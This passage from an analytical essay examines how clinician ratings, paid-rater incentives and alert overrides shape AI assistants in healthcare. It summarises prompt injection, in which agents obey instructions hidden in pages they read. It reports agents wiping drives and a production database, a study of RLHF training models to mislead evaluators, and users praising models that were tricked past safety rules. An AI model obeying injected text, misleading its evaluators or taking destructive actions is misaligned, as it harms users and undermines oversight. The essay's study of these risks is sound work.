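Critics can object that normalization of deviance is easy to see once something has gone wrong. Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024) observe in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* that people seem to find early warning signals after every major accident. Investigators rarely examine the groups that relaxed a standard and came to no harm, and some of those groups were right to relax it. A clinic could go through the same sequence as NASA, skipping a redundant test, judging that acceptable, seeing nothing go wrong and adopting a new standard, and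 end up working better.

Vaughan replies that she reconstructed what the engineers knew at the time. She stresses that neither the erosion nor the foam looked as alarming then as it did after the accidents. She also warns that hindsight biases people against NASA's reforms after Challenger, because the loss of Columbia drew attention away from any mistakes those reforms had prevented. This is a good defense of her history of NASA, but it does not show how to recognize a dangerous slide while it is happening. She acknowledges that researchers know less about organizations that began to slide and then recovered.

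The cost-benefit test from the previous section can help if the estimate of harm is based on something other than the group's own uneventful experience. Wiig and colleagues suggest listening to patients and their families, who may notice problems that staff have come to accept. They cite the inquiry into maternity care at Morecambe Bay, in England, where staff often told families that theirs was an isolated case.

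The concept of normalized deviance can also lead people to blame staff for problems caused by a shortage of money or people. *Out of this world* (Al-Gholmy, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from British hospitals, which include treating surgical checklists as a box-ticking exercise and leaving patients on trolleys in emergency department corridors. A surgical team could stop the first practice immediately, but the nurses on a shift can't end the second by following the rules more carefully.

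English and Vincent regard corridor care as a failure of the health system. They write that it is "unfair, indeed pointless" to criticize staff for cutting corners in settings with few resources. In one of their examples, a surge of cases has used up the blood screened for viruses, and junior doctors may have to decide whether to give unscreened blood to a child with life-threatening anemia from malaria. English and Vincent propose the term "system tolerated avoidable risks in care" to make clear who is responsible, and recommend stabilizing the most overstretched hospitals before introducing new treatments or technology.

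Vaughan and Rasmussen would largely agree with them. After Vaughan gave a talk at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her why they couldn't replace the kind of engineer who had raised concerns and then backed down. But her argument was that the organization would have produced the same result with different people. Rasmussen points out that practically nobody follows rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". So after an accident, investigators can always find someone who broke a rule.

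Skipping a check is just as risky for a patient with weak kidneys whether the clinician was careless or overworked. But the reason for skipping it changes what a developer should conclude from the clinician's feedback. Approval from an understaffed ward may reflect how many nurses were on duty that day rather than whether the check is worth doing.

### Rehberger's extension to AI

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents, which can do things like run commands or edit files. A model can misread its instructions, make things up, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document it reads, which is called prompt injection. Rehberger argues that developers should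 therefore treat a model's output as untrusted and put security controls, such as access checks, between it and anything it could damage.

Rehberger thinks companies are doing the opposite. Most of the time an agent works, so vendors and their customers lower their guard, and some stop having people check its actions at all because "it worked last time". Shortcuts that began as temporary become the new baseline. Competition and the wish to save money speed this up, and insecure default settings pass a vendor's choices on to customers who may never have thought about them. Rehberger's central point is that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of security. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post linking to Rehberger's, Willison (2025) wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm large enough to make headlines.

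Rehberger mentions agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database, so the harm has already occurred. But the post relies on examples and does not measure how often people check an agent's work, whether they check less than they used to, or how often unchecked work causes damage. Without those figures, readers cannot tell normalization from a reasonable decision to trust a tool that has improved.

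His examples also differ from Vaughan's case because NASA's engineers believed they had made the shuttle safe to fly, whereas AI vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers. Knowingly accepting a risk to stay ahead of competitors better fits Rasmussen's account of commercial pressure.

### How an assistant could spread a norm

Rehberger describes people changing how they treat the AI. An assistant that learns from its users can also change, and can then spread one group's norm to people who never adopted it.

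Norms usually spread more slowly, through colleagues. Vaughan describes newcomers who object to a practice, hear the reasoning behind it, learn that "this is the way we do it here", and go along. This is a weak safeguard, but the newcomer at least learns there is something to object to. If a developer trained an assistant on the reactions of one hospital's staff, the assistant might give a clinician elsewhere a recommended dose with no sign that earlier versions asked about the patient's kidney function.

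The original group may even have had a good reason to drop the question, such as a pharmacist who prevents most dosing harms. At a clinic without a pharmacist, an assistant that learned from that group to skip the question would expose patients to the full risk of 1 in 500, even though no one at the clinic had lowered their standards.

Problems already spread in a similar way in ordinary health software. *Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) uses incident reports to develop a theory of how such problems grow. Staff work around a fault, which keeps care going but hides the fault from the organization. Because many services share the same systems, a single configuration error can affect many patients before anyone notices. The theory is about health information technology in general, so it applies to a learning assistant only by analogy.

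Wide distribution would also make the harm harder for any one clinician to notice. If an update led 10,000 clinicians to skip 100 kidney tests each, at the full risk of 1 in 500, it would injure about 2,000 patients. About 8,200 of the clinicians would have caused no harm, and most of the others would have a single case, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. The developer would be better able than any of them to see the pattern, but only if it collected patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' ratings.

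## What a rating measures and what raters are rewarded for

A developer can count thumbs-up votes within minutes but may never learn what happened to the patient, so it matters what the votes mean. A clinician may give a suggested dose the same thumbs-up to say that it was right, that it came quickly, that it was pleasant to read, or that it agreed with what they already thought.

### Four meanings of a thumbs-up

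Suppose a clinician expects the standard dose and the assistant politely supplies it at once. This is pleasant for the clinician, and the dose may be right. If the assistant asks for a kidney test instead, the clinician immediately notices the delay and the challenge, but learns only later, if at all, whether the question mattered. A rating given on the spot therefore reflects speed, tone and agreement more than correctness. It is an informed judgment only if the rater could see whether the result was good.

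Experts who notice a mistake in an answer don't always vote against it. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) published all the feedback that physicians gave during a trial of an assistant at a Brussels hospital. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had failed to transcribe the surgical details in a letter. Another chose "accurate information" as the reason for a thumbs-up, then explained that the advice on preventing osteoporosis didn't suit the patient's drug. A third voted against a statement that doctors were considering palliative care because the notes didn't mention it, but added that the statement was true. The comments are well informed, but a system that learned only from the votes would get all three cases at least partly wrong.

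Some ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may express no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer because they were asked, or make up a preference on the spot. They propose checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

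Random carelessness would mostly cancel out, so a shift that large suggests inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. The shift doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

A rater's consistency doesn't show what they mean by "helpful". One person may take the word to mean informative and another to mean ready to act on. A clinician who always takes it to mean "I can act on this now" would reject the kidney question every time and still pass every consistency test.

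### The multitask problem

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, is the standard economic account of what happens when an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

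In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one that nobody can. The worker will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided, so they follow the employer's request. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker can earn more for the same total effort by moving time to that task, so they put all their effort there, however small the bonus. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract.

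The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the first helps both. Also, few workers are as indifferent as the one in the simple model. A clinician who cares about patients will keep doing some checks that nobody rewards.

An assistant doesn't need to save itself effort, but its answers compete with other demands on the user's time. Training it to please users needn't make it less accurate, and may make it more accurate when users notice mistakes. Pleasing users conflicts with safety over steps such as the kidney test, which makes an answer safer but less welcome because it takes two minutes. User approval is also easy to count, unlike the injuries the test prevents.

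### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Medicine already has a version of this problem. Most coughs and colds come from viruses, which antibiotics can't treat, but a patient who wants a prescription may be disappointed to leave without one. Clinics can easily tally patients' star ratings, but judging whether a prescription was justified takes medical knowledge. American health systems use such ratings in rankings and in doctors' financial incentives, and doctors have said in surveys that fear of a bad rating contributes to overprescribing.

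*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 68,607 video visits by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection between May 2021 and April 2022. It excludes patients with another condition that might call for antibiotics. Patients rated 47,695 of the visits (69.5%) in the app immediately afterward.

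| Prescription | Rated visits | Five stars | One star | Adjusted odds ratio for five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% | 1 |
| Non-antibiotic | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% | 1.55 |
| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.56 |

Among visits with an antibiotic prescription, about 42 got five stars for each one that didn't. Among visits with no prescription, about 12 did. The ratio of these odds (the odds ratio) is 3.4. It falls to 2.56 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 3.23) after adjusting for differences such as diagnosis, the patient's age and the length of the visit.

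More than nine in ten patients gave five stars whatever they received, and Kambam and colleagues question whether the differences in ratings are meaningful. But for a system that learns from complaints, the rare bad ratings matter most. Visits without a prescription made up 23% of all visits but received 265 of the 396 one-star ratings, or 67%. A developer who trained an assistant to avoid one-star visits would partly be teaching it to prescribe something.

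The study can't prove that prescriptions caused the better ratings. Patients who received antibiotics may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and nearly a third of visits had no rating. The doctors had also been trained to explain why antibiotics are often unnecessary. They earned excellent ratings even though their antibiotic prescribing rate was almost 75% below published telehealth rates for upper respiratory infections and 50% below for bronchitis. Kambam and colleagues conclude that doctors can withhold antibiotics and stay popular if they offer other treatments and take time to explain.

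The raters in this study were patients, so it is only an analogy for practitioners rating an assistant. The harm from an unnecessary antibiotic resembles the harm from a skipped safety step, because drug resistance appears later and mostly affects other people. But these patients preferred longer visits. Each extra minute raised the odds of a five-star rating by about 3%, perhaps because the time was spent on them. By contrast, when an assistant takes an extra minute of a clinician's time, someone else benefits.

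### Raters who are paid and raters who are working

Much of the feedback used in training comes from people whose job is to rate answers. They differ from practitioners in ways that could push their ratings in other directions.

| | Paid rater | Practitioner using an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Earns money for each rating or each hour | Usually earns nothing for rating |
| Time | Has whatever time the project allows | Takes time from patients or code |
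| Expertise | Ranges from general crowdworker to physician | Usually knows the field and the case |
| Stake | Doesn't use the answer | Uses it, though others may bear the harm |

A request for a kidney test result makes no extra work for a paid rater, because someone else would have to look it up. The request may even make the answer seem more thorough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common rating errors, including a preference for longer answers, which look more helpful, and for fluent answers that are wrong. If paid raters overvalue length while practitioners undervalue checks, a developer who combines their ratings could end up with an assistant that asks for too many safety steps or too few, depending on the mix.

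Payment schemes can also encourage particular kinds of ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes its payment scheme in unusual detail. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. They paid $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each incorrect one. With two possible answers, guessing would earn an average of $2.25. Before the training that the researchers wanted to test, evaluators in one version of the study were right about 57% of the time, which works out at $2.36 per judgment. Careful reading therefore earned about 11 cents more than guessing. Nothing suggests that these evaluators guessed, and the researchers screened them for skill, but a project that paid strangers this way without checking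 their work would give them little reason to read carefully.

Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs under a different payment scheme. A fully confident verdict earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, while saying they were unsure earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence scores as true probabilities. A model trained on such scores would learn from confidence that came partly from the payment scheme.

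The evaluators also had little time. They had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 3,800 words, which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot they typically wrote two or three simple tests for each, while the benchmark used an average of 34. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the results of the two easiest benchmark tests (0.59) than with whether the program passed every test (0.49), so they were largely rating whether a program handled easy cases.

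Wen and colleagues then trained models to earn evaluators' approval. In their three experiments, evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although accuracy hardly improved. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. For a while this was prominent evidence that training models on hurried approval teaches them to make answers look correct without making them more accurate.

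That evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. Their criticism concerns the training, so it mostly doesn't affect the pilot's observations of how students checked programs. But Wen and colleagues never compared evaluators given three minutes with evaluators given thirty, so the experiment would not have measured the effect of haste even if it had no flaws.

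More recent work on raters' working conditions has not filled this gap. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they rely on older psychology research and did not vary how much time raters had. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful conditions may shift what paid raters prefer. They propose a way to test this but report no measured effect.

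Their mathematics is useful all the same, because it explains why more data would not fix the problem. They treat the preference that a reward model learns as an average over the states raters were in. Applied to haste, with invented numbers, suppose that unhurried clinicians prefer the kidney question to the immediate dose 70% of the time and hurried ones only 20% of the time. If a share *h* of the ratings comes from hurried clinicians, the share of all ratings that favor the question is

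0.7 × (1 − *h*) + 0.2 × *h* = 0.7 − 0.5*h*

The two answers tie when 40% of the ratings come from hurried clinicians (*h* = 0.4). When half do, only 45% of the ratings favor the question, and the reward model learns to score the immediate dose higher. Collecting a million more ratings under the same conditions would make the 45% estimate more precise but would not change which answer scores higher.

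### When users find out, and when they don't

Unlike paid raters, users live with the result, which should help them correct their opinion of a bad answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this question, covers consumers' conversations with Claude, mostly on personal matters. It examined them for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to leave people with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. Examples include confirming someone's theory that they are the target of a conspiracy, declaring a user's partner "toxic", and writing a complete script for a romantic conversation.

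Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 showed the potential for severely distorted beliefs. The rates were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Disempowerment potential of any kind was almost absent from conversations about software development but appeared in about 5.6% of those about health and wellness.

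Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects.

Ratings changed when the conversation contained signs that the risk had become real. Where users seemed to have adopted the assistant's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values, approval fell well below the baseline. Some of these users sent messages Claude had drafted and later wrote that they regretted it. But where users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above the baseline, as someone who still holds the belief has no reason to mark down the conversation.

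The fall in approval is less informative than it looks. Sharma and colleagues often identified harmful cases by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are less likely to approve of it. This method would miss users who were harmed without realizing it. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. A language model classified the conversations, and people who choose to rate them may not be typical users.

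A clinician who skips a kidney test and never learns that the patient was injured most resembles the users with false beliefs, and has no reason to change the rating. Asking for ratings later would help only if the clinician had learned the outcome by then.

Users' approval doesn't pass straight into training, however. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 responses to each. They picked the best response to each prompt using a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The reward model was more neutral than users' raw votes, but it didn't reliably discourage such answers.

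In one example chosen to illustrate the problem, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both responses advise eating first. The one that gave brisk orders scored 0.838, and the one that ended by asking the user what seemed more doable scored −0.139. An extra question can lower an answer's score even when the advice is the same. This is a single case and involves no danger, but the user's request resembles that of a clinician who asks only for the dose.

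### Who rates, and what they complain about

Clinicians leave most answers unrated. In the Brussels pilot, 28 senior physicians used the assistant inside the hospital's patient record system for a month. They rated 47 of 815 eligible answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. Griot and colleagues suggest that rating competed with patient care, that skipping it was easier, and that physicians had no reason to click when an answer was merely good enough. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them.

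The rate fell further after the pilot. Over the next five months, 1,028 physicians, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers, so more than 800 users never rated anything. The busiest clinicians may be the least likely to vote. If so, a hurried thumbs-up would be a smaller danger than it seems, but developers would depend more on implicit feedback. Griot and colleagues recommend recording signals such as the time before a user's next question. Like RLinf's ten-second rule for code suggestions, that measure could penalize an answer because the user took time to check it carefully.

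With so few votes, the totals are weak evidence of how good the answers were. The pilot's nearly even split, 22 negative votes and 25 positive, could mean that half the answers were poor. It could also occur if only 163 of the 815 answers (20%) were poor, and physicians voted down 13.5% of those and voted up 3.8% of the rest.

The reasons physicians gave are more informative, and they count against the claim that hurried practitioners prefer answers that leave things out. Physicians gave reasons for 16 negative votes, and six of those reasons were omissions, more than any other category. Only one comment was a complaint about slowness, and it concerned a system that had produced nothing after three minutes. Two of the ten reasons for positive votes were "thorough explanation". One physician praised the assistant for suggesting tuberculosis, which the team had not considered, and wrote that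 they would now rule it out, even though this meant extra work.

Physicians in California made similar complaints. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten emergency and primary care doctors to assess AI summaries of patients' notes. The doctors rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and 75 negatively, and added comments to 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments by subject, and a comment could count under more than one subject.

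| Subject of comment | Times raised |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Limits on how much text the tool could handle | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| False information | 5 |
| Slow to generate | 3 |

The doctors wanted shorter summaries too. One said a five-sentence summary could have been two sentences. But they mentioned missing information nearly eight times as often as excessive length. Even if we add complaints about irrelevant, slow and repetitive summaries to those about length, complaints about wasted time total only 28. As in Brussels, some positive ratings came with criticisms that the rating didn't record.

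The California tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few pages of text, so it probably left out more than a current model would. The doctors were also working in a test system, with no patient waiting for the summary. Kahl and colleagues note that missing information is harder to spot than false information. This suggests that the doctors' 46 complaints understate how often the tool left information out.

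Neither group was rating safety steps. A doctor who complains that a summary left out a kidney transplant assessment wants the assistant to do more of the work, whereas having to answer a question about kidney function gives the doctor more to do. Someone short of time could want both fuller summaries and fewer questions without contradiction. The two studies are therefore some evidence against the idea that busy clinicians simply like brief answers, but they don't show how the same clinicians would rate an assistant that made them stop and check.

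### What chat logs add

Because explicit votes are scarce, developers also look for judgments in what people type next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chats. WildChat came from people using a free version of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, and LMSYS came from a site where people compare models. The researchers labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that in later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request.

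Much of this feedback is useful. Someone who asks for a y-axis label has looked at the chart and seen what is missing, so the request is informed. Users also didn't seem to be objecting mainly to caution. Refusals, the bluntest safety step, made up less than 3% of the model's answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

Praise was less trustworthy. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing them. In the LMSYS data, many of these users were trying to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for answering requests it should have refused.

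Software is also unreliable at recognizing feedback. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to sort every user message into positive feedback, negative feedback or none, it agreed with the human labels only 55% of the time. A training set built this way would contain many labeling errors even if the users' feedback were always correct.

The researchers then tested whether feedback improved two small models. One method trained the models toward answers that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. Vicuna's score on WildBench, the benchmark of real user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 after training on WildChat feedback. The other model, Mistral, started from a much lower score and improved.

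In a second method, a stronger model rewrote each disappointing answer to address what the user had complained about, and the small model learned from the rewritten answer. For comparison, the stronger model also answered the same requests without seeing the complaints.

| Vicuna, trained on WildChat requests | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Harder requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
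| New answers, complaint not used | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but made its answers to long, complex ones worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests already stated what the user wanted, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If so, a model trained on feedback from many impatient clinicians might respond as if the next one were impatient too, even when that clinician has asked it to check everything.

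These results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who improved a larger model's WildBench score by training it on users' dissatisfaction. They used a different method, so whether complaints help or harm a model may depend on how it is trained. Neither team measured whether its models kept asking questions that users found tiresome but needed, a habit that a model could lose even as its benchmark score rose.

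## Dismissed warnings and habitual approvals as feedback

Practitioners also react to software by ignoring its warnings or clicking through its requests for permission. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which shows an alert when an order looks dangerous and records whether the prescriber changes the order. Dismissing the alert and continuing with the order is called an override. Overrides are far more common than ratings, so a developer might be tempted to count each one as negative feedback on the alert.

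### What an override can mean

When a clinician overrides a software alert, the click doesn't show why. For example, a clinician might override an alert about a dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. The alert may be wrong because the software used an old test result. It may repeat one that the clinician dealt with yesterday, or appear when the clinician can't act on it. The clinician may have closed it without reading it. Or the alert may be accurate and the clinician may have a good reason to go ahead, such as a severe infection that justifies a full first dose.

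The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists similar explanations and rejects the idea that an override is direct evidence of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fired when a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part, so dismissing it was reasonable. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* had a similar complaint about a resuscitation prompt that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for something else.

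Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after seeing many of them, especially repeated or irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss those that could prevent harm. A habitual override reflects the software's past false alarms more than the current alert.

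### How often overrides are justified

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and assessors judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. Override rates have stayed high for about 20 years. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, prescribers at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Clinicians override some kinds of alert less often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, they overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%) about painkillers that a patient's genes make riskier.

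The review's most useful comparison comes from Nanji and colleagues, who assessed several types of alert in outpatient care between 2009 and 2011.

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85.0% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
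| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode 78 of every 100 kidney alerts, and about 69 of those overrides were inappropriate. They overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all of those overrides were appropriate. A system that learned only from overrides would treat the two types of alert as about equally unwanted.

A developer couldn't fix this by assuming that most kidney overrides are mistakes. In an intensive care study from the same review, Wong and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and assessors judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. The meaning of an override therefore depends on the type of alert, the software and the patients.

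The judgments of appropriateness have weaknesses too. Assessors mostly compared patients' charts with published guidelines, and they agreed closely with one another. However, one of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overrides was "will monitor", and Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the monitoring took place. Another common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. That history is relevant, but it is also the kind of clean record that contributes to the normalization of deviance, and it may no longer apply if the patient's kidney function has since declined.

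Inappropriate overrides seem to matter for patients. Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney alerts, the rates were 30.8 and 0. Some of these events were only potential, and the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic because patients in intensive care are unusually vulnerable.

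### Whether being busy matters

If hurried practitioners favor fewer safety steps, as the first premise holds, busy clinicians might override more alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern among 112 primary care clinicians at community health centers in and around New York City. Their data covered nearly 1.6 million alerts between 2010 and mid-2013, including drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

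They found no sign that being busy mattered in itself. Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments in a year accepted about the same share of alerts as their colleagues. But for each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If the extra reminders caused the difference, two more per appointment would roughly halve the acceptance rate. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient also went with a 10% fall in acceptance.

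After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time, and for drug alerts the rate was 99.9%. Those later overrides add almost no information, but a system that counted every click would treat them as new evidence against the alert.

This is a problem for the first premise but doesn't refute it. The number of appointments per year largely reflects how much someone works, so a part-time clinician with very short appointments could be more rushed than a full-time colleague. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure and couldn't tell which overrides were appropriate. Clinicians also accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for workload to lower the rate further.

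Other evidence on haste is thin and mixed. Clinicians in the interview study named time pressure as one cause of alert fatigue. But in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a Saudi study of 46,212 alerts, physicians overrode 22% of alerts in the emergency room, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients. Emergency staff also overrode only 3 of the 75 gene-based painkiller alerts they received. Emergency rooms may get different alerts, or the alerts may be more relevant to their patients, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

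The findings on volume suggest that if an assistant asks five pointless questions along with the one about kidney function, an irritated clinician may dismiss all six. Training on those dismissals could teach the assistant to ask about kidney function less often, even though the clinician might have answered that question had it come alone.

### Penda Health's traffic-light alerts

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, learned how much the response to an alert can depend on how an organization introduces it. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of study and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave half of these officers an AI tool called AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025.

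AI Consult runs in the background of the patient's electronic record. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns one of three colors. Green means no concern and shows a checkmark. Yellow means moderate concern and shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

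Penda defined a red alert by writing instructions and examples for the model. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red alert, and at first many gaps in the patient's medical history did too. Penda's team thought it reasonable to ask for the missing details, but acting on every alert would have required clinicians to change too much about how they recorded histories. The team therefore chose a more lenient threshold.

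This is a real example of an organization relaxing a check because of the work it created. The decision may have been right, since too many red alerts could have led clinicians to ignore all of them. After the change, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories than those without it, so the lenient version was still useful. The study didn't test the stricter version, so nobody knows what benefits were lost by relaxing the check.

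To see whether clinicians acted on red alerts, Penda measured the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's final response on at least one part of the visit was still red. When a clinician fixed a problem, the tool checked the notes again and the color usually changed. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the same measure for them.

At first, the tool made little difference. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, even though Penda's review found the red alerts generally sound. A developer who judged the alerts by these responses would have concluded that they were nearly worthless.

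Penda found several other explanations. The software had slowed as more clinicians used it, so some alerts came too late. Some clinicians typed up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. In the most serious case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible at that time, and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In a training set, this case could have appeared as a rejection of good advice.

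Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and began coaching its clinicians. Experienced colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool, and clinical leaders discussed cases in which a red alert had improved care. They asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how these compared with their peers', which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Toward the end, the rate rose again among the clinicians who had ignored the most alerts.

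Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then assessed a sample of visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made an estimated 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but these differences could have been due to chance. After the first month, the reductions were 16% and 13%. The improvement supports Penda's view that clinicians had been missing useful advice, although the software repairs and the coaching overlapped, so the study can't separate their effects.

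The alerts were more informative about treatment than about diagnostic tests. When the final response about treatment was red, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of cases, compared with 34% when it was green. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% for both colors. Clinicians who ignored red alerts about tests may therefore have missed little useful information. A single left-in-red rate does not show this difference.

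The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). Yet clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated only 12.5% of all responses. These ratings covered green checkmarks as well as warnings, so they don't show that clinicians liked being interrupted. Still, a developer could have reached opposite conclusions in the first month depending on whether they studied the ratings or the overrides.

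The study may overstate the benefits. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged visits from written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so better record-keeping may explain part of the improvement. Patients reported no significant difference in how they felt eight days later. Patients' behavior was also a poor guide to quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they felt they had got what they came for.

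### What reviewers thought of 1,000 red alerts

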